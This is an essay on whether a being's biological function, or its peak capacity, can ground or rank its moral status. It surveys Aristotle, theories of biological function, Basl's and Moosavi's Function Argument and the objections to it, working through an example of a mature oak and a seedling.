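# Ranking Moral Status by Function and Peak Capacity

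## What moral status and function mean, and how the two are linked

A being has moral status when moral agents owe it consideration for its own sake. Nearly everyone now grants this status to adult human beings, and most people grant something similar to dogs. People disagree about embryos, fish and trees, and philosophers have also asked whether whole species, ecosystems and mountains have moral status. Functional accounts of moral status start from what a being and its parts are for. Some hold that a being counts morally because it has functions of its own, others that it counts for more because it functions at a higher level. Ranking beings by peak capacity adds the claim that the level that matters is the highest one a being reaches in its life. No established school seems to defend all of these claims under a single name. They come from separate debates about the standing of plants,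 the potential of embryos, the norms of species and the degrees of moral status, and anyone who wants such a ranking has to combine them.

A function here is what a trait, an organism or an artifact is for, not just something it does. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Philosophers of biology have several rival theories about why.

### Counting, and counting for more

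The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having moral status as counting morally, at least a little, for one's own sake. An old oak may shade a playground, hold up a hillside and house a pair of owls. These are reasons to leave the tree standing, but for the sake of the children, the people living below the hill and the owls, rather than the tree itself. Kant's argument against cruelty to animals is similar. He thought that people who were cruel to animals might become cruel to people, which is a reason to be kind to a dog but gives the dog no moral status. This distinction is especially important for functional accounts of moral status, because in ordinary speech a thing's "function" is often a job it does for someone else's benefit, such as a guide dog's job of guiding its owner.

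*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's definition of moral status. A being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. "Interests" can be understood broadly here, so that a being has interests, or a good of its own, if something can benefit or harm it, even if it doesn't want anything. If a tree's functions show that some things are good for it and others bad, the tree has interests in this sense and is at least a candidate for moral status.

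In 1978, the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster distinguished moral considerability, which is whether a being counts at all, from moral significance, which is how much it counts compared with others. He also separated considerability from moral rights, so a tree could count morally without having a right to life. Two people can agree that a tree is considerable but disagree widely about its significance, so that one would cut it down only for a serious reason while the other would do it to improve a view.

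There can be a stronger reason to save one being than another even if the two have the same moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, who both think, on different grounds, that death is a great loss to an ordinary adult human but not much of one to most animals. If they are right, there is far more reason to save a person than a rabbit even if their status is equal, because the person has more to lose. So anyone who says that a mature oak has a stronger claim than a seedling should say whether they mean that the oak has more to lose or that it has higher status, meaning that its losses count for more than equal losses to the seedling.

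### Three claims about function

People who connect function with moral status may be claiming that having a function gives a being moral standing, that functioning well is good for it, or that functioning at a higher level gives it a stronger moral claim. In conversation, people tend to mix these three ideas. Someone says that a tree is striving to live, infers that felling harms it, and concludes that a great tree has more right to its place than a sapling. But many philosophers accept one of these ideas and reject another, and the dispute between biocentrists and sentientists shows how the ideas differ.

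Biocentrism is the view that all living things have moral status, whether or not they can feel. Sentientism restricts moral status to beings that can feel. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, cites Jeremy Bentham for a classic expression of sentientism and Albert Schweitzer, who coined the phrase "reverence for life", for one of biocentrism. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory*, traces two lines of thought. The first starts with Kant's respect for rational beings, which Tom Regan extended to every experiencing subject of a life and Paul Taylor to every "teleological centre of a life", meaning any organism directed toward ends of its own. The second runs from Bentham through Singer to Robin Attfield, who extended utilitarian ethics beyond sentient beings to plants.

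The two camps disagree mostly about whether a tree has interests at all, not about how much weight those interests deserve. As Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, sentientists hold that a tree has no interests because nothing can have interests without a capacity for suffering and enjoyment. In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, Sagoff reports Singer's view that one may speak of a tree's "interest" in water, but this means only that the tree needs water to grow properly, as a car needs oil to run properly.

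Singer grants that a tree can function well or badly but denies that this gives it interests in the full sense. Moosavi defends the inference Singer rejects, from an organism's functions to its good, but does not go on to infer moral considerability, because having a good of one's own is "at best a necessary condition" for it. Taylor gives every organism moral standing but refuses to rank them. According to Anderson's *Species Equality and Moral Theory*, Taylor reasons that humans belong to the Earth's community of life, that nature is a system of interdependence that includes them, and that other beings are also teleological centers of life, so the belief in human superiority is unreasonable.

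Attfield comes closest to holding all three claims. In a passage that Carter quotes, he places intrinsic value in the good of every living thing and gives complex capacities such as autonomy precedence over simpler ones, "but only where both are at stake". He adds that nobody gets priority merely for being human. In *Reply to Clare Palmer*, he calls this criterion the psychological complexity of a creature's capacities and pairs it with a second one, which puts basic interests ahead of trivial ones. He says that using both means he need not conclude that eating meat is always wrong, though he does condemn eating the products of factory farms. So even Attfield treats a higher level of functioning as one consideration among others.

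### What Aristotle argued

Attfield says he follows Aristotle in holding that a creature's good lies in developing the capacities essential to its kind. The argument behind this comes from the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle observes that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what happiness is, and proposes to find out by asking what a human being's function is. The good of a flute-player or a sculptor lies in their work. An eye, a hand and a foot each have a function, so perhaps the whole human being has one too.

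Aristotle finds the human function by elimination. He rules out nutrition and growth because plants share them, and perception because animals such as the horse and the ox share it. That leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has reason. A lyre-player and a good lyre-player have the same function, which is to play the lyre, but the good one plays it well. The human good therefore lies in performing the human function well, which Aristotle describes as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. He adds "in a complete life" because a short time is not enough to make a person happy.

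According to this argument, functioning well is good for the one who functions, and that good lies in activity. Aristotle remarks a little earlier that a person could possess virtue while asleep, or while doing nothing for a lifetime, and that no one would call such a person happy. In a note to his translation, Reeve cites a similar line from the *Metaphysics*, which states that the function is the end and the activity is the function. Attfield's appeal to developed capacities already departs from this view, as does any ranking based on what beings can do, regardless of whether they do it.

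Subtracting what humans share with other living things is a weak point for applying the argument to other species. It identifies what is peculiar to humans, but Aristotle gives no reason in that passage why their good should lie there. If we subtracted growth and nutrition from an oak because it shares them with every other plant, it is not obvious what would be left.

The idea of a peak comes from elsewhere in Aristotle's work. In *The Politics*, he says that what each thing is "when fully developed" is its nature, "whether we are speaking of a man, a horse, or a family". The nature of an oak, for example, shows in the grown tree. A few pages later he recommends studying people who are in the most perfect state of body and soul, since corrupted specimens mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Aristotle's Political Theory* adds a principle from *De Caelo*, his treatise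 on the heavens: it is best to attain perfection, and failing that, a thing is better the nearer it comes to its end. Together, these passages give something like a scale with the mature form at the top. But the scale measures a thing against its own end, so it can't be used to compare a mature oak with a mature horse.

In the *Ethics*, Aristotle asks which life is best for a human being, and in the *Politics* he asks, among other things, who should rule. He doesn't ask in either what anyone owes to a being for its own sake, so he isn't offering a theory of moral status. He comes closest to ranking claims in his argument for slavery, which ranks people by their capacity for reason and puts him at the top. He held that a person who can follow reason in others but does not have it himself is a slave by nature, and that slavery is both expedient and right for such people. *Rethinking our Assumptions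 about Moral Status* calls this the best-known attempt at a philosophical defense of slavery, and places it among the efforts to justify giving some groups of people a lower moral status by pointing to natural differences between them.

### Five steps, with two oaks

Suppose a new path through a wood will destroy either an oak seedling or the mature oak beside it. Someone proposes to spare whichever tree functions at the higher level, for the tree's own sake rather than for its shade or timber. This proposal takes five steps, each of which depends on a claim being true.

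1. Fix the function. Roots absorb water and nutrients, leaves make sugar, and the tree as a whole maintains itself and reproduces. There has to be a fact about what these things are for that would hold even if nobody had ever wanted timber. The choice of function also begins to decide the result. If an oak is for keeping itself alive, both trees are doing it. If it is for producing acorns, the seedling is not doing it at all.

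2. Derive a good from the function. Water has to be good for the oak, and not only for the oak's functioning. Oil keeps an engine running, and hardly anyone thinks that the car is better off for it. Sentientists refuse to go further than this.

3. Derive a claim from the good. It has to be true that the good of an oak gives people a reason to act for the oak's sake. Someone can agree that an axe harms the tree and still ask why that should stop them. The missing premise is a moral one, and no amount of botany will supply it. Taylor accepts a premise of this kind, and for him the two oaks are then equals.

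4. Choose the stage of life at which to measure capacity. Today the mature oak makes more sugar than the seedling, and acorns besides. But one might go instead by the lifetime peak, the highest capacity a being actually reaches at any point in its life. That favors the mature tree only if the seedling would never grow to match it, which nobody standing in the wood can know. One might go by potential, the capacity a being could develop from its own nature whether or not it ever does, or by the species norm, the capacity typical of healthy mature members of its species. Either of those puts the trees roughly level. For the ranking to mean anything, one of these measures has to be the right one, and for some better reason than that it delivers the verdict its user wanted.

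5. Compare beings of different kinds. Two oaks can share a scale. If the path could also go through a wolf's den, there has to be a measure on which a wolf and an oak both have a place. Anderson mentions the claim that being an unsatisfied wolf is better than being a satisfied oak, and without such a measure it is hard to see what would make that true or false. Attfield's psychological complexity would do the job, and it puts the wolf above either tree. It also gives both oaks nothing, so it cannot be the measure that set the mature one above the seedling. And a higher place on the measure has to bring a stronger claim with it. The two oaks needed that premise as well, before there was any wolf: that the big tree makes more sugar is a fact about trees, and a person can accept it, and accept that both trees count, without thinking that the big one counts for more.

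## Deciding what a being's function is

The proposal to spare one oak rather than the other started from claims about what roots, leaves and acorns are for. Philosophers have at least five accounts of what determines something's function. They usually start with the heart, because hardly anyone disputes what it is for. They disagree about hearts that fail, plants whose climate has changed, and whether an animal as a whole has a function. Most of the biological accounts come from people who wanted to explain how biologists reason, not to rank claims to protection.

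### Causal roles

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) attacked the assumption, made by almost every recent writer on the subject, that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. An artificial pump can circulate an animal's blood and keep it alive, so from circulation we can infer only that there is a circulator of some kind, not that there is a heart. Cummins thought that function explains a thing's presence only in artifacts. Someone put the upright piece on a sundial because they believed its shadow would tell the time. But suppose the upright piece is a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, and the local people have told the time by it for centuries. The fragment's function is still to tell the time, but that isn't why it is there.

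On Cummins's causal-role account, a part's function is whichever of its capacities helps to explain some capacity of the system that contains it. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker or machine can do a particular task, and that task is the worker's or machine's function. In the same way, the heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system carries nutrients and waste.

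Cummins's definition doesn't depend on evolution. If flying became a waste of energy for pigeons, and even made it harder for the species to survive, Cummins would still say that their wings have the function of enabling flight. The definition is also very broad. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm, 2012) repeats two well-known complaints, that it gives tectonic plates the function of causing earthquakes and clouds the function of making rain to fill the rivers.

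A part must also be able to do something for that to be its function. A heart that pumps weakly can still have the function of pumping and perform it poorly, but a heart that cannot pump at all does not have that function. Cummins grants that people say things like "its function is to prevent accidents, though it can't", but he attributes this to designers' intentions, which he sets aside. A whole organism has a causal role only within something larger. Cummins objects to philosophers who assess an organ by what it contributes to the survival of the species. He argues that they either assume without argument that maintaining the species is a function of the organism or fail to explain why such contributions count as functions.

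### Selected effects

Larry Wright had defended the assumption that Cummins rejected. *Against etiological function accounts of interests* (McShane, 2019) quotes his definition, in which the function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z results from X's being there. Philosophers call such accounts etiological, because they define a function by the causes of the thing that has it. Wright meant his definition to cover watches as well as hearts. A watch has a second hand because a designer wanted seconds to be easier to read, and animals have hearts because of natural selection.

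Taken literally, the definition is circular, because a heart's pumping can't bring that same heart into existence. The selected-effect account avoids the circularity by appealing to earlier generations. Past hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and that is why there are hearts today. On this account, a heart's function is the effect for which past selection preserved hearts. The sound of a heartbeat helps some people survive, because doctors use it to diagnose disease, but it is not the heart's function because hearts did not spread for that reason. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, criticize the account but describe it as the most widely accepted etiological one in biology.

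Defining function by evolutionary history handles malfunction well. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because ancestral hearts spread by pumping, so it counts as malfunctioning. Holm thinks this is the main reason biocentrists have found the account attractive. The philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to base the standard on statistics instead, by asking what a part normally contributes to survival and reproduction in creatures of that sort. Holm repeats Karen Neander's reply that if most people suddenly went blind, Boorse's standard would imply that eyes were no longer for seeing, whereas we would naturally say that most eyes had stopped working. Holm also cautions that a functional standard gives nobody a reason to act. For example, a leaf can photosynthesize poorly without anyone being obliged to help it.

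Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that a part's selected function may have little to do with what the part does now. They acknowledge Peter Godfrey-Smith's revision of the selected-effect account, which counts only recent selection. Under this revision, some traits that stopped being useful long ago no longer have functions, but a trait's function still depends on its past. Although Millikan helped found the selected-effect account, her *Biofunctions* (2002) allows for both selected functions, which she calls "proper functions", and causal roles, which she calls "Cummins functions". She counts useful traits that evolved for some other reason and useful by-products of evolution among the Cummins functions.

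Selected functions belong primarily to parts and traits, but John Basl extends the idea to whole organisms. According to Moosavi, Basl holds that an organism's ends are whatever selection favored in its ancestors at the level of individual organisms. William FitzPatrick takes the gene as his unit and concludes that the ultimate function of an organism and all its parts is to spread its genes. People who agree that functions come from selection can therefore still disagree about what an oak's function is.

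### Self-maintenance

Mossio and colleagues wanted an account of function that explains why a part exists, as Wright's did, but is based on what the part does now. They start from systems that help to keep themselves going. A candle flame stays hot enough for combustion to continue, vaporizes the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh oxygen. The flame thus sustains the burning that produces it, and they call this circular dependence closure. They argue that closure creates a standard for how the flame should behave, because the flame must behave in certain ways or go out.

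For its parts to have functions, a system must be differentiated as well as closed. Mossio and colleagues call a system differentiated if it builds distinct structures that do distinct jobs, as a living cell does. The cell's membrane, for example, controls what enters and leaves, and the cell uses some of what enters to repair the membrane. In a flame, many chemicals contribute to a single pattern, and there is no way to separate what each does to maintain it. On this organizational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain a closed and differentiated system that produces and maintains the part. The heart qualifies because it pumps blood around a body that grows and feeds the heart.

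The standard for a heart therefore comes from what the body needs to continue. A heart that pumps too weakly falls short of this standard. A heart that has stopped contributing anything is a harder case, since its contribution gave it its function. A defender of the account has to say that a body organized in this way still needs a heart to pump, even when this one has stopped.

The whole organism's goal is to stay within the range of conditions in which it can exist. Flames and hurricanes also have goals in this sense, though their parts have no functions. The definition doesn't mention ancestors, which matters for organisms without an evolutionary history. Moosavi still counts the account as etiological because it explains why the part exists, while Basl calls it nonetiological. Both can accept that the relevant causes lie in the organism's own workings, not in its descent.

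### Designers and kinds of life

The designer's intention is the obvious guide to an artifact's function. A chef's knife has a curved blade so that it can rock on the board, and the blade has this function because the whole knife is for cutting. A knife that won't cut is a bad knife, even if it can do other things. The design account depends on the history of how someone made the thing, rather than the history of its ancestors. Use may also matter. Cummins suggests that a stone has the function of sharpening knives if someone regularly uses it that way.

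On the design account, a natural heart has no function unless someone designed it, but the mechanical pump that replaces it does have one. Some philosophers think that talk of function in biology is only borrowed from talk about artifacts. *Two directions for teleology* (Cooper, 2017) describes a view on which biologists speak of organisms as though someone had designed them, because selection resembles a designer choosing materials, but no one has to take this talk literally. If this view is right, the argument about the two oaks fails at its first step, which needed a real fact about what roots are for.

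Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot judge a living thing by the standard of its kind. Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, explains that they begin with sentences like those in field guides, such as "bobcats breed in the spring", which Thompson calls natural-historical judgments. This sentence describes how bobcats live, without implying that all or even most of them breed in the spring. A bobcat that doesn't match the description is defective. Some general statements don't set a standard like this. Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, but a mosquito without the virus is not defective. Thompson answers that natural-historical judgments, unlike the one about mosquitoes, fit together as means and ends. Peacocks have bright tails in order to attract mates, and attracting mates has a place in the life of a peacock.

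On this life-form account, a heart is for pumping because pumping blood is part of how animals of that kind live, and a heart that does not pump is defective. A part functions well if it helps the whole organism flourish in the way its kind does. An oak, for example, needs deep, sturdy roots to flourish as an oak. The account doesn't depend on natural selection, but it does depend on which kind the individual belongs to, which is partly a fact about things outside the individual.

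FitzPatrick objects that biology has no use for functions of this sort. Male elephant seals fight violently for control of a harem because males that fought left more offspring. On his view, fighting is therefore a biological function, even though it often injures the seals and sometimes kills them. Micah Lott replies that reproducing is part of how a seal flourishes. Moosavi thinks ant colonies give FitzPatrick a better example. The queen and her sterile workers struggle over the ratio of males to females, and this behavior has an evolutionary function even though it doesn't raise the colony's output. Moosavi also worries that Thompson relies on everyday descriptions of living things, which could be wrong, as everyday ideas about motion were. Moosavi prefers to defend the view by arguing that biologists need organizational functions, which already presuppose some idea of an organism's flourishing.

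| Account | Why the heart is for pumping | Can a part malfunction? | Parts or the whole organism? | Does it depend on history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Pumping helps to explain circulation | Only if it can still do the job to some degree | Parts; the whole only within a larger system | No |
| Selected-effect | Past hearts spread because they pumped | Yes | Parts; Basl and FitzPatrick extend it to the whole | Yes, on ancestry |
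| Organizational | Pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart | Yes, but a part that contributes nothing is a hard case | Parts; the whole has the goal of continuing to exist | Not on ancestry |
| Design | It isn't, unless someone designed it | Yes | Both, in artifacts | Yes, on someone's intentions |
| Life-form | Pumping has a place in the life of the kind | Yes, as a defect | Parts, judged by how the whole flourishes | Not on selection, but on membership of a kind |

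### A stick and some crystals

The philosopher Mark Bedau describes two cases in which something without life seems to pass a test for having a function. In one, a stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there. The stick is there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there. This is all that Wright's definition requires, yet hardly anyone would say the stick's function is to make a backwash.

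The selected-effect account doesn't give the stick a function, because the stick has no ancestors that reproduced by making backwashes. The stick is a problem for any account on which keeping itself in place is enough for a thing to have a function. Mossio and colleagues can exclude it by their second condition, since the stick doesn't produce distinct parts that make distinct contributions to keeping it there. A causal-role theorist can accept that the stick plays a role in the system of stick, rock and stream. Accepting this implies nothing about what the stick ought to do, but the example shows that a causal role is a weak basis for moral status.

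*Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau 1991) gives the other case, which is aimed at natural selection. Natural selection needs things that vary, pass on their variations, and reproduce at different rates because of them. Clay crystals might meet all these conditions. A crystal grows by adding layers that copy the pattern below, including its flaws, and when it breaks, the pieces can start new crystals. If a certain flaw makes crystals grow or break in a way that leaves more copies, that flaw will spread. In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen sets this case in a world without life, where nothing has a function.

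This is a serious problem for the selected-effect account, and for Wright's definition too, because the flaw is there because of what it does. Nguyen considers a repair that limits selected functions to the parts of living things. That excludes the crystals unless they are alive, as Nguyen notes they would be on a controversial view of life that Bedau himself later defended. But the repair creates a problem for anyone who hopes to base moral status on function, since the aim was to find something about the organization of living things that would explain why an oak might count and a stone does not. If selection produces functions only in living things, then being alive is at least part of the explanation, and someone still has to say why it matters. Basl and Ronald Sandler instead hold that a history of selection is sufficient for having genuine ends. They must then either accept that the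 crystals have ends or explain why the crystals' history doesn't count.

The organizational account does better here, because a crystal does not have to do anything to keep existing. The life-form account applies only to forms of life, so it excludes both the stick and the crystals from the start, but for the same reason it can't explain what is special about living things.

Bedau suspected that value is missing from these cases. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Both tend toward an end state, but only the woodpecker is directed toward a goal, and he thinks the difference involves what is good. If he is right, anyone who decides what a being's function is has already made a judgment about its good, so the first two steps of the argument about the oaks are no longer separate.

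### One organism, two sets of functions

The choice between these accounts can reverse a ranking. McShane imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate. Its stomata, the pores in its leaves, release a lot of water, which keeps the plant cool. Then the climate turns cool and dry. The selected function of the stomata is still to release a lot of water, though doing so may now kill the plant. On the organizational account, this is no longer a function, because it no longer helps maintain the plant.

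Now suppose that a mutant grows beside it, with stomata that release much less water. If function depends on ancestry, the mutant's stomata are malfunctioning and its neighbor's are working perfectly, but if function depends on present self-maintenance, the mutant is the one that functions well. Someone who wanted to protect the plant that functions at the higher level would first have to choose between these accounts, and could not settle that choice by studying the leaves further.

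Reproduction causes the same trouble on a larger scale. Cummins points out that in some species, including certain salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the animal. Selection favored salmon that spawned, so a salmon that spawns and dies has done what selection equipped it to do. But spawning does nothing to keep that fish alive. Spawning would have a function again if we treated the whole lineage of salmon as the system that maintains itself, but that function would serve the lineage, and the proposal was to protect a being for its own sake.

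The mature oak differs from the seedling in producing acorns. Natural selection gave acorns a function, so if selection determines function, the mature tree performs one more function than the seedling. But acorns do nothing to maintain the tree that drops them, so they don't affect the comparison if only self-maintenance counts.

None of these accounts ranks functions as higher or lower. Selection preserved photosynthesis in oaks and keen eyesight in hawks, and nothing in either history makes seeing a higher function than making sugar. We can rank the parts of a single organism by how much its survival depends on them, since a hawk can live without a few feathers but not without a heart. But that ranking also puts the heart above the parts of the brain that a hawk could live without. Aristotle put reason above growth and perception, but he didn't derive that order from the fact that each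 has a function. The accounts that allow for malfunction let us say that one heart pumps better than another, but anyone who thinks that seeing is a higher function than pumping needs some other reason for it.

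## From functioning well to having a good of its own

People say that watering an oak is good for it and that pouring acid on its roots would harm it. As Moosavi points out, they may be speaking metaphorically or projecting their own interests onto the tree. Anyone who thinks we should spare an oak for its own sake has to show that such statements are literally true. Since an oak has no feelings or desires, biocentrists usually appeal to its functions.

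### The Function Argument

Goodpaster argued in 1978 that plants could count morally. He thought their "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves" made it hard to deny that they have interests. Taylor similarly described an organism as a "teleological centre of life". A tree's growth, repairs and adjustments to drought or shade all serve the same end, and Taylor took this to show that the tree was pursuing its own good. Attfield appealed to the development of a creature's essential capacities. According to McShane, he called a capacity essential if the species would not be the same species if most of its members lacked it. By this standard, an oak that survived for years as a leafless stump would not be flourishing.

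These writers share a line of reasoning that Moosavi calls the Function Argument. In its simplest form, the argument is that all living organisms have a good of their own because they are goal-directed, functionally organized systems. Whatever helps an organism's parts perform their functions is good for the organism, and whatever hinders them is bad for it. Even a being with feelings can have interests of this kind. Gary Varner, another biocentrist, gives the example of a cat who badly wants to go outside. It may still be in her interest to stay indoors, where she is less likely to have an accident or catch fleas, and Varner thinks her biological functions explain why.

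The argument may seem to depend on an idea of natural purpose that biologists gave up long ago. Moosavi replies that many philosophers of biology now think biologists can't do without functions, and that several accounts of function are compatible with a scientific view of the world. A more serious difficulty is that the argument moves from how organisms work to what is good for them. Singer rejects that inference, and those who object that a knife is functionally organized too are making much the same point.

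### Basl's two definitions

John Basl has given the most developed version of the argument. He fills the gap between functions and interests with ends, using two definitions that Moosavi reports:

- A thing X is good for a nonsentient organism O if and only if X promotes one of O's ends, and bad for O if and only if X frustrates one of them.
- O has E as an end if and only if, in the ancestral population that O descends from, there was selection for E at the level of individual organisms.

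Suppose an oak's ancestors often faced fires, and trees with thick bark survived them and left more offspring. Growing thick bark is then one of the oak's ends. A fungus that thins its bark is bad for the oak, even if the forest never burns again. Basl derives ends directly from selection so that he doesn't have to say which account of function is correct. He also requires that the selection took place among individual organisms, which avoids the question of whether a whole organism has the ends of its parts.

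Basl thinks a theory of interests should base them on objective facts rather than on a fanciful likeness to human beings, and shouldn't reduce them to someone else's interests. It should also explain why what is good for an organism is good for *that organism*. He explains this by saying that the ends belong to the organism, so it benefits when it attains them. Realizing ends, he says, "seems, quite intuitively, good for the thing that has them".

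Moosavi finds two inferences here, one from functions to ends and one from ends to interests. If roots have the function of absorbing water, they are supposed to absorb it. Basl explains this by selection, arguing that roots are there because ancestral roots absorbed water, so absorbing water is what they are there for. He then infers that if an oak has the end of growing thick bark, it is better off with thick bark. Moosavi thinks both inferences are plausible for organisms but denies that a history of selection can support either. Basl accepts that an oak has a good but rejects biocentrism, because he thinks interests like the oak's generally have no moral significance.

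### Why a causal history is not a benefit

Moosavi objects to inferring ends from functions because nobody chooses anything in natural selection. Thick-barked trees survived more fires, so there are now more of them. This explains why the bark is thick, but it doesn't make thick bark an end. Bedau's clay crystals might also undergo selection, and hardly anyone thinks they have ends. If Basl stipulated that an "end" is whatever selection has favored, the crystals would have ends by definition, but we would have no reason to think that attaining an end was good for the thing that attained it.

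The inference from ends to interests leaves open who benefits. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits, not the eyes. An exercise routine has the purpose of making someone fitter, but the routine itself does not benefit. Basl's definition makes the organism the beneficiary, which seems right. But the same history produced hearts and whole animals, and it does not explain why the animal benefits from its heartbeat while the heart does not.

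Moosavi thinks the organizational account, which bases functions on self-maintenance, fails for the same reason. She describes Justin Garson's example of panic disorder. After a panic attack, a person worries about having another and watches for bodily sensations that might signal one. They also avoid the place where it happened, so they have fewer chances to learn that their fears were false. These effects help sustain the disorder, which keeps producing them. Garson argues that panic disorder therefore meets the organizational account's conditions of closure and differentiation, though doctors regard it as a dysfunction. A defender could reply that the system that matters is the person, whose life the disorder disrupts. But they would then need a reason to care about the person's continuing and not the disorder's, and the obvious reason is that only the person's continuing is good for anybody.

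McShane argues that performing a selected function can harm an organism. The plant in her example has leaf pores that keep releasing water after the climate has turned dry. If the plant's good consisted in performing its selected functions, it would be doing well even then. McShane calls this view of the good deeply conservative, because it treats whatever helped an organism's ancestors as best for the organism now. She adds that a defender who insisted that keeping its ancestral functions simply is the plant's good would be begging the question.

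Basl answers that ends can be nested. The pores release a lot of water. In the old climate this was the right rate of water loss, which helped the plant survive and reproduce. Basl, following the philosophers Goode and Griffiths, holds that all of these correctly describe what the pores are for. In the dry climate the plant attains only the narrowest of these ends. McShane responds that interests would then have to depend on the broadest ends, survival and reproduction, whereas biologists choose whichever description suits their question. She adds that, on this account, a new mutation could never be good for a plant, even if it saved the plant's life, because the mutation has no history of selection. This is a good objection to views that equate interests with the functions of parts, but it may not defeat Basl's own definition. If survival is one of the plant's ends, anything that promotes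 its survival is good for it, including a new mutation.

But survival and reproduction can conflict. McShane imagines a plant that responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds instead of its own upkeep. It dies, but it leaves more offspring than it otherwise would. She calls this self-sacrifice and concludes that a plant's welfare can't consist in its reproductive success. Basl could agree only by giving survival priority over reproduction, and the history of selection offers no reason to do that, since survival spreads a trait only if it leads to offspring. The natural reason to do it is that surviving is better for the plant. McShane relies on such a judgment herself when she openly assumes that if anything is bad for living things, dying is.

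### The circle

If we need to know what is good for a plant before we can say which of its ends count, the argument starts to go in a circle. For an oak, the steps are these:

1. What is good for the oak is whatever helps it to function well.
2. The oak functions well when its parts and activities serve its ends.
3. Of all the things that the oak tends to do or bring about, its ends are the ones that are good for it.

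Together, these steps imply that what is good for an oak is whatever helps it attain what is good for it. This is circular, so it gives someone who doubts that anything can be good for an oak no reason to change their mind.

We can't simply drop the third step, because we need some way of telling an oak's ends from everything else that happens to it. Oaks grow leaves and make acorns, but they also drop limbs and go hollow. Every oak dies, and most die before they produce an acorn, so an end can't be whatever happens most regularly.

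We could identify ends without mentioning what is good, as Basl does with selection and Holm does with self-maintenance. This avoids the circularity, but the first step then becomes a claim that needs a defense. The leaf pores count against that claim if selection determines ends, and panic disorder counts against it if self-maintenance does. McShane also asks Holm why the ability to maintain oneself should determine whether one can be harmed. People who depend on others for their survival are no harder to harm than anyone else, and ethicists usually think that this dependence makes their interests stronger.

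The other option is to say that an effect is a function only if it is good for something. This would explain why functioning well is good. But to show that an oak's roots have functions in this sense, we must already know that the oak, or something else, has a good for them to serve. Biocentrists must therefore either define function without reference to value and lose its link to a good, or include value in the definition and assume the good they wanted to derive.

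### Replies to the dilemma

Moosavi accepts a definition that refers to value. She follows Bedau and Peter McLaughlin, who hold that pumping is the heart's function only because it leads to something good, such as the animal's survival. Wright, whose definition of function began the etiological tradition, has since come to accept a view of this kind. On this view, functions don't give an oak a good. They are evidence that something with a good is already there, much as a water bowl on a kitchen floor is evidence of a pet. Moosavi restates the Function Argument accordingly:

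1. Living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organized systems.
2. A thing has a function only if some entity with a good of its own benefits when it performs that function.
3. At least some of the functions of an organism's parts don't depend on the ends or interests of anything outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions must therefore be the organism itself.
5. So all living organisms have a good of their own.

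This version explains who benefits. Pumping blood is an end for the heart only because it serves the animal's ends, so it is the animal that benefits. But a dog's survival is an end for the dog whether or not it serves anyone else.

Moosavi concedes that the charge of circularity is "not entirely off base". But she points out that philosophers of biology debate whether functions involve value, and that their reasons have nothing to do with the moral status of plants. A sentientist could therefore accept the second premise without conceding anything about oaks. That premise also requires only that there be some beneficiary, and the third and fourth premises are needed to show that the beneficiary is the organism.

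Moosavi acknowledges that her argument fails if the value-based account of function fails. Many philosophers of biology reject that account because they think it is incompatible with a scientific view of the world. Others think that biologists use several notions of function for different purposes. Moosavi also says that her argument can only clarify what we commit ourselves to when we describe something as functionally organized. It can't independently establish which entities have interests or what those interests are.

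These answers clear Moosavi of begging the question, but sentientists can still reply. They can accept that functions require a beneficiary and conclude that, because an oak has no good, its roots have no functions in this sense. The roots would still have causal roles and selected effects. Sentientists would then have to show that these are enough for everything botanists need to explain. Philosophers of biology haven't settled whether they are.

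Thompson and Foot, who judge living things by the standard of their kind, would deny that we have to define either function or the good first. On their view, as Moosavi explains, we learn what it is for a peacock to flourish from all the general statements about how peacocks live, taken together. We therefore learn what a peacock's bright tail is for and what its flourishing is at the same time. Similarly, nobody can explain checkmate in chess without mentioning the king, or why the king matters without mentioning checkmate, but people still learn the game.

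The life-form reply shows that the ideas can depend on each other without being confused. But a person can understand chess perfectly and not see why anyone should care about winning, and a sentientist can understand the descriptions of oaks in biology and field guides without thinking that an oak has a good of its own. A biologist couldn't settle the matter either, in Moosavi's view, because a full account of what it is for an organism to live well lies outside biology.

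The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who combines Aristotle's account of the good with Kant's ethics, distinguishes functional good from final good. In *The Human Good*, she describes a thing's functional good as whatever tends to maintain or promote its ability to serve its function, as oil does for an engine. A final good is an end worth pursuing for its own sake. In *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature* (2020), Korsgaard asks why we use the same word for both. We call a car good if it does what cars are for, but a person's life doesn't seem to be for anything.

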